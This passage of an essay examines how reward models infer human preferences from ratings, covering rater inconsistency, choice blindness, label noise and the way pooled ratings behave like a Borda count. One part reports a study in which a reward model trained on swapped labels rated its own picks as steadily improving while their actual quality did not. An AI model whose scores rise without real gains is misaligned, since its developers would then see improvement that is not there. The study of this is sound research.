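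Economists face the same problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they deal with it. If someone chooses among three options in each of ten situations, there are 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent observed frequencies, because the three in each situation must add up to 100%. Economists can work out the other rewards if they know the form of people's errors and assume the reward of one option in each situation. When they are confident of the reward, they can infer beliefs instead, for example by assuming that a player serving in a match wants to win it.

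Weaker assumptions about how a person chooses let us infer less about what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) found that assuming she gradually learns to choose well isn't generally enough to recover all her preferences, because she may reveal little about the options she learns to avoid. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice does give guarantees on the error in the inferred preferences, but she can follow that formula exactly only if she can estimate every option's value perfectly.

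An apparent mistake may also come from being forced to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that when people can't rank two options, they may fall back on a secondary criterion, so a rational person can appear irrational. If the rater finds one answer clearer and the other more thorough, and can't say which is better overall, she might use length to break the tie without wanting length or mistaking it for quality.

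### Other feedback and her own account

A developer could study behaviour other than ratings, but that is open to interpretation too. A rater who shortens long answers before forwarding them might like long answers herself but think her colleagues prefer short ones. Jeon and colleagues' method for combining several kinds of feedback assumes that the same reward underlies all of them and that the machine has a roughly accurate model of how people err in each. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already applies to a complete record of her editing, forwarding and rating, so more kinds of behaviour help only with assumptions like these.

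The developer could also pay her a bonus for picking the more accurate answer, much as Knox and colleagues told their workers what to aim for. If she still chose the longer answer every time, that would be strong evidence that she mistakes length for accuracy, but it wouldn't show that she wanted accuracy before the bonus was offered.

Asking a person what she wants seems easier than inferring it from records of her. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) supports asking with a short proof. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of a person but call for different actions, any method that relies only on those records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. More records of the same kind don't help, but a reliable statement of her preference does, and so does an experiment that would turn out differently in the two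 worlds.

It is hard to know whether the statement is reliable. When someone says "I wanted accuracy, and I was wrong", her words are also behaviour, and the habit account can explain them as another habit. Armstrong and Mindermann mention question-order effects, like the one in the survey about communist reporters, and add that people are partly blind to their own biases. In one study they cite, people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

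These are good reasons not to treat everything people say about themselves as final, but they don't make all of it equally doubtful. The gambler who realised he had ignored his odds could point to the number he had overlooked. If someone marks the factual errors in the longer answers and the rater starts choosing the shorter ones, she can give the same kind of explanation, and her new choices support it. Steinhardt and Evans mention a general version of this idea, that people's choices after enough reflection are a reliable sign of their true values. This is also an assumption, but it is far more plausible than assuming that the rater gets what she wants every time she clicks.

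### Looking inside the decision

The theorem concerns what people do, so how they reach a decision might still reveal more. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. He can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence.

Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning hand. The rewards in these two accounts are opposites, yet both predict that she calls. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell which account was right by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate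 it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%.

This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain, so researchers would have to establish what each part represents before they could use brain data to determine what a person wants.

Less ambitious evidence about the process already exists. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their response times reflected how much closer one bar was than the other, while their choices carried almost no information about this. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. They also tended to choose whichever bar they looked at longer, though they may have looked longer because they were already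 leaning towards it. The task had a correct answer and didn't involve taste, so the experiment shows only that the process can contain information that the choice leaves out. A recording of gaze could show whether the rater who picks longer answers read them or only scrolled to check their length.

### Whether there is a fact to find

The theorem assumes that the rater has a reward function and a planner, and proves that her behaviour doesn't determine which ones she has. It doesn't show that there is no fact about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann refer to the "true decomposition" of her behaviour, which presupposes that one exists.

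The theorem implies that there is no fact of the matter only if nothing except behaviour could settle the question. A strict behaviourist believes this, while a mentalist would say that the four accounts describe different causes of her clicks. The theorem is compatible with both positions, but the poker example favours the mentalist, because the two versions of Alice plainly differ in what they are trying to do.

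Armstrong and Mindermann also present their result as an instance of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is misleading in one respect. Whether the rater wants accuracy is a factual question about her, and facts about how she reads and decides could bear on it, even though whether a system ought to give her what she wants is a moral question.

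Facts about how people make decisions might also not favour any one account of what they want. Christiano thinks that progress in cognitive science is much more likely to reveal that the question of what a person wants "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether people want many of the things they appear to want. The theorem would hold whether or not there is such a fact, so the evidence would have to come from studying how people make decisions.

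## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

A simple way to study how someone decides is to ask her the same question again. If a rater picks poem A on Monday and poem B on Thursday, it is tempting to conclude that she had no preference for Monday's rating to measure. But anyone who thinks that ratings are noisy measurements should expect some contradictions. If she picks A with probability p each time, and the two occasions are independent, then

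P(same answer twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who chooses between two answers at random repeats her choice 50% of the time. If she favours one answer with probability 0.75, she repeats her choice only 62.5% of the time, and with probability 0.95, she does so 90.5% of the time. On 20 repeated pairs, the rater with probability 0.75 would repeat herself 12.5 times on average, and the rater who chooses at random would do so 10 times. Low repeatability can therefore mean a weak preference or none, and it is hard to tell which from a small retest.

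Consistent answers don't prove that a rater has a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair by almost four to one. A rater with the same habit would look highly consistent on a retest that kept the answers in the same positions, so careful researchers change the order.

### Asking again days later

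In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details they had supplied. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for pairs where they had called it "slightly better".

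A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8 in the formula. This is approximate because participants could also say that the two answers were about the same, and switching to that option counted as not repeating their choice. Someone who clicked at random, but used that option as often as people did in the main study, would have repeated their choice about 41% of the time.

The measurement view predicts this pattern, because noise should change a rater's answer less often when the preference is strong. But with so few comparisons, the difference between 73.9% and 58.6% could easily be due to chance. The average may also combine fixed preferences with random answers, as it could for Converse's voters.

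Because the figure for slight preferences was low, the researchers kept only the 291 pairs with "much better" judgments. Their reward model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, about as often as people had repeated such judgments. A model can be right more often than a rater repeats her own answers. If a rater makes her usual choice with probability 0.8, she agrees with herself 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts that choice is right 80% of the time.

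In a larger retest, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as their time on the waiting list and the years of life they stood to gain. In the bigger of two studies, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with their positions and the order of the details varied.

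Boerstler and colleagues had participants choose between the same two patients repeatedly, and measured stability as the percentage of times a participant picked the patient she chose more often. Stability was at least 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for three divisive pairs. Random choices would score about 59% over 20 repeats, rather than 50%, because the measure counts whichever patient was chosen more often, so most participants weren't guessing. But only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time for every pair, and individual scores on the divisive pairs ranged from 50% to 100%.

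The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. If someone picks her usual patient 86% of the time, any two of her answers to the same question will match about 76% of the time, which is near the 73.9% for strong preferences between chatbot answers.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers. In one version of the analysis, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73% for models of different people and about 89% for models of an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule. So real people varied more than errors in fitting the models would explain. But the imaginary participant always applied the rule correctly, so the comparison doesn't show whether people changed their priorities between sessions or applied the same ones inconsistently.

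### Scores that move by 15 points or more

Developers seldom ask anyone to rate the same chatbot answer twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats, or near repeats, in two existing collections. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests are. Both scales go up to 100. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's shifts between scores.

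By this standard, 20% of the PRISM pairs (136 of 683) and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs (240 of 673) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency is routine and not limited to a few unreliable raters.

The PRISM figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers. When a rater gives different scores to different answers, she may simply think one is better. A wider search of PRISM produced tens of thousands of pairs, and 54 to 55% of them were inconsistent whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. How closely the prompts matched made little difference, so much of the variation probably came from the answers. The 56% for the median rater is close to this figure and may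 be too high for the same reason.

In 44 cases, one person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types, based partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an exchange and whether it could reasonably be judged in more than one way.

They classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. In one, a rater scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 (32%) were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another. Four were measurement artifacts, meaning the rating process had failed. In one, a chatbot just repeated the user's question, and the rater scored it 47 one time and 1 the other.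 The remaining case was a genuine preference that hadn't fully formed. A rater gave 63 and then 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a political statement about people who lead insurrections.

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. The link they report between content and type also results partly from how they labeled the cases. All 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges were labeled non-attitudes, but the researchers had treated an exchange being empty as a reason for that label.

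The rater may also have given the greeting different scores because she didn't know what number an adequate greeting deserves, even though she found it adequate each time. She might then choose it over a rude reply every time, and comparisons would reveal a stable preference that her scores had hidden.

The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the requests in three pairs differed only in wording, yet a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one request seemed clearly worse to the researchers, but raters scored it more than 15 points below the milder one 7.9% of the time.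 A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse.

The two reactor requests had average scores of 79.6 and 64.7, so the rewording shifted scores in one direction overall, unless raters saw a real difference between the requests. Two requests about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some raters must have moved up and others down by similar amounts. That could be random variation, or personal reactions to the wording that cancelled out. Researchers could separate the two by showing people the same wording twice, but PluriHarms did not do this. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, one of two rewordings had a statistically significant effect.

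Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistent raters affect majority verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = (variance of her scores within the theme) / (variance expected from the same number of her scores drawn at random)

Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. In simulations with panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests compared with drawing from all raters, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers found no trait, such as age, education or politics, that predicted the ratio well enough to screen raters in advance.

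However, the ratio doesn't measure whether a rater would score the same request the same way twice. Requests about privacy can range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater might score five of them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Her variance would be high even if she gave identical scores next week, while a rater who gave all five 95 would have none. The filter may therefore remove discerning raters along with erratic ones, which could also help to explain why the remaining raters are stricter. Filtering can change a verdict without improving it, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

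### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

Wu tested whether raters notice when a page misreports their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of these choices, a page displayed one of the two answers and asked them to justify picking it. Four of those ten times, the page displayed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

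Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used pictures of faces, 87% of swaps went undetected.

One of Wu's participants picked an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by linking him to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

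Raters may still have had good reasons for their original choices, because choosing between two texts is a different task from later recognising the chosen one. Someone who has just read two unfamiliar answers about Columbus may pick one for a good reason and then forget which sentences it contained, especially if the page hides the other answer and tells her she chose the one shown.

The participants' explanations support this interpretation. In 69 of the 200 cases, they described the answer they had originally picked, although the page was displaying the other one. These people evidently remembered what they had liked. In another 42 cases they described the swapped-in answer, and 71 explanations were too vague to match to either. (AI systems classified the explanations, with manual checks.)

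An unnoticed swap shows that people are poor at monitoring their own choices. To find out whether the first choice had a basis, a researcher would need to show people the same pair again and see whether they chose differently. Wu leaves such retests to future work. The 42 explanations that matched the rejected answer are better evidence against relying on raters' written reasons. People can sincerely describe the merits of an answer they didn't choose, so the merits a rater describes may not be the reason for the choice.

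Earlier experiments that Wu cites offer stronger support for the idea that people construct their preferences. When experimenters swapped people's choices between faces, the swaps carried over into later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. If a rater comes to like an answer more because she believes she chose it, her second rating partly depends on her first. A retest will then make her preferences look more settled than they were before the first rating.

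### What swapped labels do to a reward model

To test how much unreliable ratings would matter, Wu also trained reward models on the same Anthropic collection with some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels deliberately swapped. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved for a small model when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and for a larger one at 32.6%. Yet the small model's accuracy at predicting unaltered test ratings fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

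The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. If a fraction s of labels are swapped at random, the share of ratings for A changes from p to

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

For the goldfish poems, randomly swapping 30% of the labels turns a 70% majority into a 58% majority. The fitted gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.32, but poem A still scores higher. Random swaps shrink the gap but reverse it only if they affect more than half the labels, so a test that only checks which answer scores higher will hardly detect them.

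The damage from wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost disappeared in both models. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu takes this as a warning, since raters are probably least reliable on close pairs. But the experiment reversed every close pair it selected, whereas a rater who has no preference and chooses at random would reverse only about half of them. Random labels give the model no information about those pairs, which is less harmful than labels that are consistently wrong.

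Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. The model trained with half the labels swapped picked answers no better than random ones, but its own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who looked only at those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement. That model also tended to rank longer answers higher, although its training labels carried no information about quality. Because another reward model judged the picks, the results show a loss of agreement with the original ratings, but not whether those ratings matched what people wanted.

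The 91% from the human experiment doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in practice, because the platform had already recorded each choice before the swap. The retest on chatbot answers gives a more relevant estimate. If p = 0.8, a fifth of ratings go against the rater's usual choice. But existing datasets already contain contradictions of this kind, and Wu added errors on top of them.

### Telling the explanations apart

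Contradictory ratings have at least four possible explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | If raters see the same pair in the same words | If researchers change something |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Contradictions on easy pairs as well as close ones | Fewer contradictions when raters take more care |
| Weak preference | Contradictions mainly on close pairs, with a lean that emerges over many repeats | A small improvement to one answer raises its share of choices |
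| No preference | Each answer wins about half the time, however many repeats there are | A small improvement makes little difference |
| Sensitivity to wording | Few contradictions | New wording shifts the choices |

Inattention is a poor explanation for the inconsistent kidney choices. Participants were almost perfectly stable on the easy pairs. A confirmation window let them correct slips, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. On the divisive pairs, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took longer on average (for one pair, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1), and leaving out quick answers didn't raise stability. However, Boerstler and colleagues excluded sessions in which people failed attention checks, so their results can't show how common carelessness is in ordinary rating work.

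Paid raters can be consistent about text. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two chatbot answers were, then scored some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and their scores were highly stable. They were judging similarity rather than preference, but they had to read the answers just as carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistencies in their data persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Still, a rater who gives 47 to a chatbot that only repeated the question probably didn't read the reply.

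Weak preference is the explanation that best fits the kidney study. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail about the patients, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. On the divisive pairs, participants' answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Some of this correlation may come from the method itself, because the repeated answers were also used to estimate the weights. Estimating the weights without those answers would be a fairer test.

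Some ratings probably express no preference. A few people chose each patient about equally often on a divisive pair, but that alone doesn't show that they had no view. They may have thought the two patients equally deserving, or been unable to weigh them against each other, like the woman choosing between two countries. A small improvement in one patient's prospects would decide the choice only for people who thought the two equally deserving. A much larger improvement should eventually sway anyone who cares about both patients' needs, but not someone with no view.

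Researchers can mistake sensitivity to wording for the absence of a preference. Suppose a rater picks A over B 90% of the time under one wording and 10% of the time under another. If she is asked twice, her answers match 82% of the time when the wording stays the same, but only 18% of the time when it changes. Someone who pooled equal numbers of her answers to each wording, without recording the wording, would find that she chose A half the time, as if at random. Like the gamblers who preferred one bet when choosing and the other when pricing, she responds predictably to each way of asking, but she may have no preference between A and B that holds under both.

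A rater may also come to understand the task differently between two ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second scores agreed more closely with each other (a correlation of 0.68) than with their own first scores. A shared change in how they understood subjectivity could produce this pattern, but errors of attention wouldn't.

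Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the strain of the work may also change what raters reward, though they present this as a hypothesis, without data. If raters chose the warmer of two answers 50% of the time when rested and 80% of the time after hours of distressing material, and 40% of ratings came from strained raters, the warmer answer would get 62% of the choices. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only make that figure more precise. Retesting raters at the end of every shift wouldn't reveal the problem either. Researchers would need to compare the same people's choices when rested and when strained, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public datasets usually record nothing about a rater's state or what the rater saw earlier.

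Even a clear finding of weak preference wouldn't decide between the measurement view and the report view. A rater might have a fixed but slight preference for A and identify it correctly 80% of the time. Or, like the person Zaller and Feldman imagined, she might answer from whichever consideration comes to mind, when 80% of her considerations favour A. Both raters would produce the same pattern of ratings. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what a rater is thinking about before she answers. If reminding her of considerations she already accepts can regularly reverse her choice, she is probably forming the preference as she answers.

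## What disagreement between raters shows

Two raters can disagree with each other even if each makes the same choice every time. Suppose a user tells a chatbot she has just been diagnosed with diabetes and asks what to do. Answer A explains diet and blood-sugar tests in detail. Answer B is shorter and begins by reassuring her. When developers ask ten raters which answer is more helpful, six choose A and four choose B.

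If six of ten raters choose answer A over answer B, the split could have several causes. Answer A may give a wrong blood-sugar figure that four raters noticed and six missed. All ten may have understood both answers, but six would want details in the user's position and four would want comfort. They may also agree about what a chatbot should do but interpret the rating question differently, with six taking "helpful" to mean informative and four taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Or two raters may firmly prefer A while the other eight have no view and click at random, which gives A six votes on average.

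The reward model receives six votes for A and four for B in every case.

### Separating wants from meanings

An error about a shared fact is the easiest of these to test for. Researchers can point out the wrong figure and ask again, and if the six raters switch to B, they had missed the error. Random clicking shows up in a retest. If eight of the ten raters click at random, about 60% of the ten will repeat their answer (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), whereas nearly all raters with firm wants will repeat theirs.

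Raters who understand "helpful" differently will each give the same answers when asked again, so consistency checks can't detect the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or using differential item functioning analysis, which psychologists use to find test questions that people answer differently even though they match on the trait the test is meant to measure.

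Researchers could also ask the ten raters separately which diabetes answer is more informative and which is more comforting. If all ten say that A is more informative and B more comforting, they agree about these qualities and must differ in how they get from them to "helpful". A rater may give more weight to comfort because she thinks "helpful" includes it, or because she thinks the user needs it. To find out which, researchers can avoid the word and ask which answer gives more usable medical information. If all ten choose A and are content for the chatbot to write it, they disagreed only about the meaning of "helpful". If four choose A but say that the chatbot should still write B, those four want something different from the chatbot than the other raters do.

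Raters may disagree because they read "helpful" differently or because they have different values, and the two can be hard to separate because a rater's values may influence how she reads the word. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal if raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Disagreement over an undefined "helpful" fits both categories, because the unclear guideline makes raters fall back on their own beliefs.

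People in different groups often want different things. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Random answers could produce those totals, but 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) calls this kind of variation systematic rather than random, because a model can learn it. Random clicking alone can't explain such a pattern, but the pattern could still arise because groups use a word differently.

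### Studies of why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of disagreement in two collections of ratings of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed.

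Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each collection and recorded likely reasons for the dispute, sometimes several for one pair. The most common reason was length, recorded for 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting was recorded for 20% and 32% respectively, requests with more than one reasonable interpretation for 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers for 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not rater mistakes.

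Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts without asking the raters, and two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a reader can usually find a plausible reason in those differences. Their "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which raters may miss or judge more or less harshly, but they had no category for raters who clicked carelessly or had no view. Reading some undisputed pairs in the same way would have shown whether differences in length were more common where raters disagreed.

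Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, changed the task instead. They took 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Two people judged each pair, once by choosing between the answers and once, at a different time, by scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Annotators were told to judge "quality", which the researchers deliberately did not define, so different understandings of the word could affect the results.

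Two people gave the same verdict (A, B or neither) on 59% of pairs when they chose between answers, and on 54% when the researchers worked out the verdict from their scores. One person's choice matched the verdict from her own scores 60% of the time. By this measure, people disagreed with themselves across formats about as often as they disagreed with someone else within one format. Weighted kappa, a measure that allows for chance agreement and the size of each disagreement, was somewhat higher for the same person (0.50) than for two people (0.40 and 0.38).

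The pairs that caused strong disagreement in each format had an overlap of only 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap should have been higher if stable tastes or meanings caused most of the disagreement. Chance alone would give about 0.11 to 0.15, so some pairs probably were divisive in themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the format and the choice of raters matter more than the particular answers. But with only two raters per pair, one rater's mistake can make a pair look divisive or hide a real disagreement.

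Making people choose one answer can also exaggerate their differences. In the Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues let participants accept as many of the three answers as they liked, and participants accepted more than one in 70% of cases. Two people who are happy with both diabetes answers may still pick different ones if they have to choose. Majorities accepted answer A on 79 prompts and answer C on 73, but the study reports that A was the single most accepted answer on 57 prompts and C on only 14. But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, so the rule for breaking ties may explain much of A's lead.

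PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, covers a far wider population, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Chua and colleagues cite it as showing that preferences about AI depend on the person and the context. Some participants also gave very different scores to identical answers, so the differences between people's scores can't all reflect differences in what they want.

### A majority for A and a higher average for B

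Even if every rater is careful, understands the question and has a settled want, it isn't obvious what their combined ratings measure. Suppose that A is better by 3 units for 60% of people, and B is better by 6 units for the other 40%. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so people in the first group pick A about 95% of the time and people in the second group pick it about 0.25% of the time. The share of all choices that go to A is

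0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−6) = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.573

A therefore wins about 57% of the ratings, and the reward model scores it 0.29 above B. But B is better on average, because 60% of people get 3 more from A while 40% get 6 more from B, which makes the average difference 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6.

The fitted gap of 0.29 gives the correct chance, about 57%, that a person picked at random will choose A. It doesn't match either group's preference, since A is better by 3 units for one group and B is better by 6 for the other. It also isn't the average of their preferences. If B were better by 60 units for the second group, the average would favour B by 22.2, but the fitted gap would barely change, because people in that group already choose B almost every time. Developers who treat the 0.29 as the amount by which A is better for people will train the system to write the wrong answer.

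If each person rates the pair once, people with strong, opposed preferences could produce the same ratings as people who all slightly prefer A, with a gap of 0.29. Retesting would distinguish the two groups, because people with strong preferences would repeat their choices 94% of the time and people with the slight preference would do so 51% of the time.

The claim that B is better on average also depends on comparing units of utility between people. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies using average utility with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that society's preferences do too, that society treats everyone symmetrically, and that it is indifferent between options whenever everyone is. Society must then rank options by the sum of people's utilities. But the theorem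 doesn't show how to put two people's utilities on one scale, and ratings don't supply that scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, a utility gap of 6 means only that someone would choose B about 99.75% of the time, and a person can choose tea over coffee that reliably without caring much about it.

### Pooled ratings as a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but doesn't reach the reward model, including who the rater is, which criterion she is applying, what day it is, and any lapse of attention. They proved that when hidden context varies, the usual training method, a Bradley-Terry fit, ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

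Borda count is a voting rule. An answer's count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other answers. Suppose there are three answers, 60% of people prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. If nobody makes mistakes, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
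| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B wins the most comparisons overall because everyone prefers it to C. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B's score about 0.3 above A's and predicts that 42% of people would choose A over B, although 60% do. Without C, A would come first. The answer the system learns to write can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

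Choosing B isn't obviously bad, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda favours such consensus options and suggests this may be one reason models can feel like "the safe average".

People can also gain under Borda by misreporting what they want. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. A rater who understood this might choose C over B to help A, and her rating would then be neither a measure of what she wants nor a sincere report of it.

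Siththaranjan and colleagues also show why the method can miss how much an answer matters. In effect, it replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile in her own ranking and averages the percentiles. They imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. This saves the majority a small inconvenience, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Limiting the influence of strong preferences has some benefits, though, because a system that followed the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

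Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on its shape. These conditions would hold if people mostly agreed about quality and each had small quirks of taste. They fail in the 60–40 example, where the deviations are lopsided, at 3.6 units towards A for the larger group and 5.4 towards B for the smaller. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the hidden context stays hidden, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

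### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model learn a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, it gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. This is Thurstone's law from 1927 for uncorrelated reactions, and the model learns both numbers for each answer. One pair can't determine the spread, because a 57% majority fits both a small gap with little variation and a larger gap with more. Comparisons with many answers say more. An answer that 60% of people love and 40% hate will win about 60% of its comparisons against mediocre and poor answers alike.

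The researchers tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The combined data didn't tell the model which criterion applied, so the raters' different standards were a known source of hidden context. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves and not from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

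The drop shows that the method can detect mixed criteria, which retesting the raters would miss. But it can't identify them as the cause, because raters who want different things would produce a similar spread. The researchers knew the cause in this dataset only because they knew how Anthropic had collected the ratings.

Knowing the spread still helps identify harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The second version of the new method did so 32% of the time using average scores, but only 13% of the time using pessimistic scores, which are the scores each answer had only a 1% chance of falling below. It predicted which ordinary answers people found more helpful with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Pessimistic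 scores work better here because a harmful answer that follows the user's request scores well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a system trained on pooled ratings can fall short of the best available average. They describe the reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. Their measure is distortion:

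distortion = (highest average utility that any system could achieve) / (average utility that the method achieves), in the worst case

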